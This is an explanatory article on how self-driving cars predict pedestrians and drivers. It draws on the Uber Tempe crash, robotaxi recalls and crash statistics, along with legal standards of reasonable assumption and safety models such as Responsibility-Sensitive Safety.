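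| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from the typical goal of its class and the object's earlier positions. The goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was normally to continue along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it ignored all the earlier positions. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but after each change the software treated her as a new object with no past movement.

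The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could still use such a person's speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one, which the NTSB also attributes to her being away from a crossing.

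The positions and lane widths in the NTSB's report imply that Herzberg walked about 10 feet between 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before the impact. A much simpler forecast, that she would keep going in the same direction at the same speed, would have correctly placed her in the SUV's lane when the SUV arrived.

### Why the car didn't brake in time

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned a path around an object it had classified as stationary. At 1.2 seconds, it determined that it could no longer steer around the object and that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking in such an emergency. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and the pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over.

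When the second was up, the car still didn't brake hard. Uber had limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the software would brake that hard only if that could prevent the crash. Otherwise, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

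Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so the pause was only part of the problem. At the permitted rate of 5 metres per second cubed, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking, but it had only 1.2. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking at this rate without the pause would have slowed the car by only 8 or 9 mph. Uber later raised the limit to 20 metres per second cubed. With that limit and no pause, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph. Better braking rules could therefore have made the crash much less severe, even with the same late prediction.

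### What else went wrong

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

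People are bad at supervising a machine that seldom fails, and the NTSB criticised Uber for doing too little about this. The company had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB found that Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing contributed to the crash.

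Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system switched on, using 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but they suggest that braking as late as 1.4 seconds before impact could have saved her, partly because a slower car would have given her time to walk clear.

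Uber changed the software as well. The new version kept an object's movement history when its classification changed, and it treated crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, it classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the impact, predicted that she would cross, and stopped the car from hitting her. Because Uber had changed several things at once, the simulation can't show how much of the improvement came from the new goal.

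### Breaking a rule for good reasons

Uber's software assumed people would follow the traffic rules, which is different from assuming they are rational. Arizona law prohibited Herzberg from crossing where she did, and signs on the central reservation directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. But if she was going to a point directly across the road, using the nearest crosswalk would have meant a detour of about 760 feet, or two minutes at her walking speed. The central reservation also had a brick surface that looked like a path. A rational-choice model in which pedestrians value their time would predict that some will cross there.

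Uber knew that pedestrians jaywalked. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely came across jaywalkers. The company trained its operators for this with motorised dummies on a closed course. After the crash, the city of Tempe replaced the brick paving with rocks that were hard to walk on, which makes sense if pedestrians respond to convenience as well as to signs.

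It is harder to say whether a rational-choice model would have predicted that Herzberg would walk in front of an approaching car. The car's headlights would have been visible to her from 350 feet away, so a model that assumed she had noticed the car and judged its speed correctly might have predicted that she would wait. The NTSB couldn't determine whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake. In any of those cases, crossing could have been a reasonable choice. The methamphetamine level in her blood strongly indicated impairment, and the NTSB thought the drug might have affected her perception and judgment.

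The car had no access to any of this information, but it didn't need it. A noisy-rational model that included crossing as a goal would have assigned some probability to her continuing to walk, and could have raised it with every step she took towards the SUV's lane. A bias model of how people misjudge the speed of cars might have helped further, but the software failed at a much earlier stage because it left out crossing, a common and understandable goal.

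### Recalls over wrong predictions

Manufacturers in the United States report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator. A robotaxi recall is often a software update that the company has already installed. In several of these reports, the company names a wrong prediction as the fault.

One recall followed a crash in June 2022, when a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, was turning left across oncoming traffic. Another car approached at about 40 mph, above the 25 mph limit, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that the other driver would turn right, into the robotaxi's path, so the robotaxi stopped partway through its turn. The other driver went straight and hit the side of the robotaxi near the back.

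Like Uber's software, Cruise's wrongly predicted that a person would follow the rules. The driver was already speeding and would have had to brake hard from 40 mph to make the tight right turn, so the speed was a reason to doubt that the driver would turn. Cruise argued that it was reasonable to expect a turn from that lane, and that stopping avoided the more dangerous of two possible collisions. The company stopped its robotaxis from making these turns, then gradually allowed them again after an update that improved the software's predictions. It reported that with the update, the robotaxi would have taken a different path and avoided the crash.

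Cruise had recorded one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. The true rate is hard to estimate from a single event, and could plausibly be anywhere between one in 22,000 turns and one in several million.

Waymo's 2024 recall concerned physical motion. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo robotaxi coming up from behind in that lane hit it. The tow truck carried on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes the fault as a wrong prediction of how a vehicle towed this way would move. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo updated the software in all 444 affected vehicles.

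The tow-truck driver was using the wrong lane, but correcting the software's mistake required a better model of how a towed pickup moves, not a theory of the driver's goals. The second collision shows a danger of using the same software in every car. Identical programs will tend to make the same mistake, while two human drivers might well have reacted differently. Cruise had a similar problem in 2023. According to NHTSA, its software could wrongly predict the movement of vehicles that bend in the middle, such as articulated buses.

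Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also issued a recall after its software wrongly predicted what a person would do, but this time it predicted that a driver would not give way. In April 2025, a car was edging out of a driveway in Las Vegas towards the lane of an empty Zoox robotaxi. The software predicted that the car would keep going, so the robotaxi slowed down and steered right, according to the company's statement in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*. But the other driver stopped to let the robotaxi pass, and the vehicles collided. Nobody was hurt.

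Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the fault as "an inaccurately confident prediction", which could lead to a crash at speeds above 40 mph. A rational driver creeping out of a driveway may go or stop, depending on whether they have seen the robotaxi and how big they think the gap is. A less certain forecast would have favoured a plan that was safe in both cases. Zoox paused its driverless service, kept the robotaxis off faster roads in Las Vegas for a few days, and had updated all 270 vehicles by 17 April. The report doesn't explain how the update changed the predictions.

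Zoox had recalled its software weeks earlier because its test vehicles had braked too hard. In April 2024, a motorcycle hit a Zoox test vehicle from behind in Las Vegas after the vehicle braked unnecessarily for a cyclist beside it. Four days later in San Francisco, another test vehicle wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle weaving through traffic and braked hard, and the motorcycle ran into the back of it. Zoox told NHTSA that it didn't consider either problem a defect but filed the recall anyway. Uber had introduced its one-second pause to prevent this kind of needless braking. Designers of collision warnings for pilots face the same trade-off.

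These recalls are a poor guide to how often predictions go wrong. A company usually has no reason to report a bad forecast that didn't lead to a crash, and it may disagree with the regulator about what counts as a defect. Cruise filed its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) because NHTSA suggested it, according to the report.

Waymo's recalls in 2026 were for other faults, including that its cars could drive into flooded lanes and freeway construction zones. In November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

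### What crash rates reveal about prediction

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in the five areas that the company analyses. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three for the robotaxis and 58 for human drivers. Because three is a small number, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The robotaxis also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off. All these figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

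A 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues, cited in Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), also found that Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. The types of crash are more relevant to prediction than the total. A 2025 study of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles found 96% fewer crashes at intersections and 92% fewer involving pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. If the software often badly misjudged whether other people would stop or go, it would be hard to achieve such low rates where those judgements matter most.

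Jang compared the types of crash that robotaxis and human drivers had between 2021 and 2024, using data from all the companies that report to NHTSA. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for robotaxis as for human drivers. A language model sorted the crashes by type from the companies' written descriptions, and Jang couldn't directly check its accuracy for this type. But the model would have had to miss more than half of these crashes to account for the whole difference.

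In the more serious rear-end crashes, robotaxis hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

However, low crash rates don't show that the predictions are good. A robotaxi may rarely crash while turning left because it forecasts oncoming drivers accurately, or because it waits until nobody is coming. Robotaxis also can't be drunk or distracted by a phone, and their sensors cover every direction at once, so they could crash less often than people even if they were worse at predicting what others will do. When a forecast is wrong, another driver may also brake or swerve in time to prevent a crash.

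Even when a wrong forecast leads to a crash, the crash may look like someone else's mistake in the statistics. In crashes where one vehicle was turning into the other's path, robotaxis were stationary at the moment of impact 42% of the time, compared with 5% for human drivers. Cruise's robotaxi had stopped because of a wrong prediction when the speeding car hit it, yet the police put most of the blame on the other driver. Anyone who had only the crash data would find it hard to distinguish this from a crash in which the robotaxi sensibly stopped and the other driver failed to.

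Uber's crash record before Herzberg's death did not reveal the fault either. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, according to the NTSB. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. The test car hit something in only two, a bent post in one and a parked car in the other, and no test car hit a pedestrian. But operators routinely met jaywalkers, to whom the software assigned no goal. If Uber had compared the software's forecasts with where those jaywalkers actually went, it might well have found the problem before anyone was hurt.

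## What drivers and automated cars may assume about others under law and safety standards

The software in Uber's and Cruise's cars wrongly predicted that people would follow the traffic rules. Human drivers make the same prediction all the time, and after a crash a court may have to decide whether a driver was entitled to make it. That question is separate from what other people were likely to do, and the court's answer affects who pays for the mistake.

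### Common follies and the principle of trust

In the 1940s, a bus hit Annie Upson on a pedestrian crossing in London's Baker Street while the traffic lights were in the bus's favour. According to Pedestrian Law Scotland, another vehicle had stopped at the crossing and blocked her and the driver's view of each other. She won damages at the trial, and London Transport appealed. The trade magazine Commercial Motor reported that one appeal judge thought the driver had done everything possible to avoid her, but the other two disagreed because the driver's view was obstructed. The House of Lords also ruled for her in *London Passenger Transport Board v Upson* (1949), according to Commercial Motor's *L.T.E. Loses Lords Appeal on Crossings*.

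Her claim relied on a regulation about how fast drivers could approach a crossing, but Lord Uthwatt, one of the judges, also stated a wider principle that drivers must not assume everyone else will take reasonable care, because experience shows that many people don't. Drivers needn't expect "folly in all its forms", but they must allow for the forms it commonly takes.

Mr Justice Humphreys, who had awarded Mrs Upson her damages, found for London Transport in a case from about 1950. A girl had got halfway across a road against the lights, then turned back and ran into a bus. Commercial Motor reports his view that London's traffic would have to stop if drivers had to wait for everyone to reach the pavement, even people in no danger from them.

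By contrast, German law's principle of trust (*Vertrauensgrundsatz*) lets drivers who follow the rules rely on others to follow them too, unless they have a reason for doubt. Austria has the same principle, and *Principle of Trust*, by the Austrian law firm Harlander & Partner, lists the main exceptions. Drivers can't rely on children, people with a recognisable disability or anyone who is obviously breaking the rules. They also can't rely on others when an attentive driver would have noticed the danger, or when they are careless themselves. Germany's road traffic regulations also require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake near children, older people and those who need help. In the 1960s, some German lawyers wanted to abolish the principle of trust and make drivers expect more mistakes.

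Both approaches let drivers make some assumptions, but they start by placing the burden of mistakes on different people. Suppose slowing down at a half-hidden crossing on a green light delays each driver by five seconds. If someone steps out unseen one time in 500, drivers lose a total of about 42 minutes for each pedestrian they protect. If it happens one time in 50,000, they lose about 69 hours. Under *Upson*, drivers have to accept the delay when the mistake is common, while pedestrians bear the risk of rarer mistakes. The principle of trust initially leaves the risk with whoever breaks the rule, but German courts don't apply it to violations that are typical and frequent. For example, a driver who has to give way must allow for moderate speeding by drivers with priority.

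"Common" is a vague test, and it leaves out how bad the result would be. In the earlier left-turn example, the waiting car should stay put if more than 0.5% of oncoming drivers fail to stop. Few people would call failing to stop common if one driver in 100 did it, but at that rate the car should not turn. English courts do consider the seriousness of the harm and the burden of avoiding it when they decide whether someone was negligent.

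British judges have taken both approaches. Commercial Motor's *Safety Run Wild* describes a Scottish case about a bus on a major road and a vehicle from a side road. One judge said that the bus driver was entitled to assume the other driver would obey the sign. In a later English case, *Lang v London Transport Executive*, the judge declined to follow the Scottish decision and relied on the Lords' remarks about pedestrian crossings. The magazine thought those remarks had little to do with side roads.

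Drivers or their insurers sometimes have to pay damages even when the driver was entitled to the assumption they made. Since 1945, English courts have been able to reduce an injured person's damages by that person's share of the blame. In Germany, a vehicle's holder is liable even without being at fault, though the victim's own fault can reduce the payment. CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* notes that a 2017 amendment doubled the maximum liability for personal injury to €10 million for highly and fully automated driving. Children under ten are generally not liable for damage they cause in an accident with a car. A German driver who reasonably trusted a pedestrian to wait may therefore avoid a conviction, while the car's insurer still pays part of the pedestrian's damages.

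### Eight metres of road

A judge can decide after a crash whether an assumption was reasonable, but an engineer has to turn it into a number beforehand. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a way of doing this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, and presented RSS as a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It has five rules:

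1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the car in front.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Don't insist on having priority if another driver fails to yield.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, as long as doing so doesn't lead to a different one.

To follow the first rule, a car needs a gap that is long enough even if the car ahead suddenly brakes hard. The smallest safe gap is:

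gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

The speed of the car behind is v, and the speed of the car in front is u. The car behind takes time ρ to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at rate a until then. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front brakes at a rate of at most B. The first three terms add up to the distance the car behind needs to stop, and the last is the distance the car in front covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

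Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The car behind takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². In the worst case it travels 10.4 metres before braking and 57.8 metres while braking, or 68.2 metres in all. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be 43.2 metres. The table shows how the gap depends on the assumption about the other driver. The last column is for a lane in which every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly this gap.

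| Hardest braking assumed of the car ahead | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 18 m | 3,100 |
| 6 m/s² | 35 m | 1,800 |
| 8 m/s² | 43 m | 1,500 |
| No limit | 68 m | 980 |

Assuming braking of 8 m/s² instead of 6 therefore uses about 8 more metres of road per car and reduces the lane's capacity by about a sixth. If the car assumes no limit on braking, it has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic couldn't flow normally under that assumption.

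A following distance calculated for a car ahead braking at 6 m/s² could be too short to prevent a crash if that car brakes at 8 m/s². In the worst case, the car behind would still be moving at about 29 km/h when it hit the other car, but that requires several things to go wrong together. A gap of about 18 metres would be enough if the car behind kept a steady speed during its response time and then braked at 6 m/s². The formula's pessimistic assumptions about the car behind can therefore offset some underestimation of how hard the other driver will brake.

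RSS is a robust method because it sets limits on what others may do and prepares for the worst case within them. The safe gap is the same whether the driver ahead brakes for a good reason, by mistake or out of malice, so nobody has to decide whether that driver is rational. But the limits are assumptions about people, and RSS offers no guarantee if someone exceeds them.

Within the limits, RSS offers a proof that a car following its rules will not hit the car in front. The car sets off only when the gap is safe. If the gap later becomes unsafe, the car must start braking within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula guarantees that this braking is enough to avoid a collision each time the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked version of the proof for following distances.

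Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof because they thought test driving could never provide enough evidence. They put the chance of a fatal crash at about one in a million per hour of human driving, and argued that society would expect automated cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing this would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. Showing only that a car is as safe as a human driver would take more than 30 million miles. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are many times the 30 million but less than 1% of the 30 billion.

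### Who decides what is reasonable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that regulators should set the limits in RSS, because those limits determine what every driver may assume about everyone else. The decision is only partly technical. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS tries to separate assertive driving from aggressive driving, and that the difference depends on what a particular society accepts.

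In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that specifies which assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour a developer's safety model must consider in a set of traffic scenarios. These include how hard the car ahead might brake. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) asks whether a car passing a pedestrian should allow for the person to "jump laterally into the road at moment's notice", or only for what experience suggests is foreseeable. A car that always allowed for the jump would have to drive very slowly past every busy pavement.

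The standard's main weakness is that it lets developers choose the values. One company could assume that cars brake at no more than 6 m/s² and another could assume 8 m/s², and both could comply. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) gives guidance on choosing values, updating them as a situation develops, and checking the results. That should make a careless choice harder to defend, but the guidance doesn't set a common limit. Some flexibility is justified because a car can't brake as hard on ice as on a dry road.

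The speeds regulators tell designers to assume may be unrealistic. In *Letter on Using Realistic Pedestrian and Cyclist Velocities*, the European Transport Safety Council and other groups objected to the speeds in European Union rules, which required automated vehicles to avoid pedestrians moving at up to 5 km/h and cyclists at up to 15 km/h. The groups considered these speeds too low for cities. In two seconds, a cyclist at 15 km/h covers about 8 metres and one at 25 km/h about 14. A car designed only for the slower cyclist could fail to prepare for a faster one who reaches its path in time to be hit.

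### The careful and competent driver

International rules now set a general standard for automated cars but don't fix most of these numbers. In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations approved two sets of requirements with similar content. The first is a global technical regulation. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), which covers an earlier draft, explains that after approval each participating country, including the United States, starts its own process for adopting some or all of it. The second, UN Regulation 185, would let participating countries recognise each other's approvals of automated vehicles.

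Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The earliest it can take effect is therefore the end of January 2027.

Under both sets of rules, an automated car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". In *The UN GTR for ADS*, the security company AUTOCRYPT describes this as preventing deaths and injuries that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". According to Consumer Reports (2026), the draft global regulation required cars to obey traffic rules, detect and respond to relevant objects and events, react properly to priority vehicles, prevent collisions and avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably. These duties apply in critical situations and during failures as well as in normal driving, so a car can't be designed only for people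 who behave as they should.

Such a standard is hard to test. Consumer Reports called the comparison with a hypothetical human driver insufficient without objective criteria. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that the rules rely less on tests with fixed pass marks than on a manufacturer's safety management, its written case that the car is safe, and monitoring on the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed text for the official guidance, which tells manufacturers to explain how they apply the standard but doesn't favour any one method. They could compare the car with a reference driver or look at particular kinds of behaviour. The UN forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

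A comparison with average drivers, such as the one in Waymo's published crash statistics, includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A competent and careful driver would have fewer crashes than that average, so beating it isn't enough to meet the standard.

Britain uses almost the same words in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027. British criminal law already defines careless driving as falling below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, so judges have long experience with the idea. *Upson* suggests that part of meeting this standard is allowing for common mistakes, as a careful driver does, but it doesn't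 settle whether an engineer should assume braking of 6 or 8 m/s².

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) examines UN, EU, British and German rules and recommends that regulators define safety and risk explicitly. Clear definitions would also help manufacturers, who now have to guess how a regulator or court will judge their assumptions after a crash.

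### Fixed assumptions or learned forecasts

A car could use fixed limits like those in RSS, or learn from recordings what people tend to do and adjust its forecast to each situation. Fixed limits are easier to check. After a rear-end crash, an investigator can find out how hard the car in front braked and whether the car behind kept the required gap. Such checks are much harder with end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from recognising objects to deciding how to drive. A Japanese proposal from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, says these systems respond flexibly to traffic, but that people can't easily see how they reach decisions, reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of an accident.

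Fixed assumptions can also be fairer to people who obey the rules. If drivers must allow for every common violation, the more often pedestrians ignore red lights, the more often everyone else has to slow down. A forecast that learns from behaviour has the same effect, and pedestrians who notice the cars' caution may take advantage of it. The principle of trust gives pedestrians less reason to do this, because a driver with a green light doesn't normally have to slow down for an adult who shows no sign of stepping out. That could change if crossing on red became typical.

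But a fixed assumption can be easy to check and still be wrong, as Uber's assumption about jaywalkers was in Tempe. *Upson* requires evidence about behaviour, because nobody can know which mistakes are common without observing people. The exceptions to the principle of trust also require a driver to adjust to the person ahead. A car can't apply these exceptions if it can't recognise a child or notice erratic driving.

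The two approaches can work together. RSS doesn't specify how a car chooses its actions, so a learned system can drive as long as it stays within the RSS limits. A car might always keep at least the 35-metre gap from the earlier example, and extend it to 43 metres when it predicts that the driver ahead may brake unusually hard. If the prediction is wrong, the car either leaves up to 8 metres more than it needed or has only the minimum gap. That minimum still has to be adequate, and regulators would need data on real braking to set it.

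It is riskier to let a forecast make a car less cautious than the fixed limits require. Suppose a car needs three seconds to turn left, and an oncoming driver is 30 metres away and has slowed to 4 metres per second. Even if the driver accelerates at 3 m/s², they will take about 3.3 seconds to arrive. The waiting car can turn without predicting the driver's choice, provided the driver accelerates no harder than that. If the driver is still doing 15 metres per second, they could arrive in 1.7 seconds with the same acceleration. A car that turned then would be relying on its prediction that the driver will stop, and the manufacturer would have to show that a careful and competent driver would have relied on it too.
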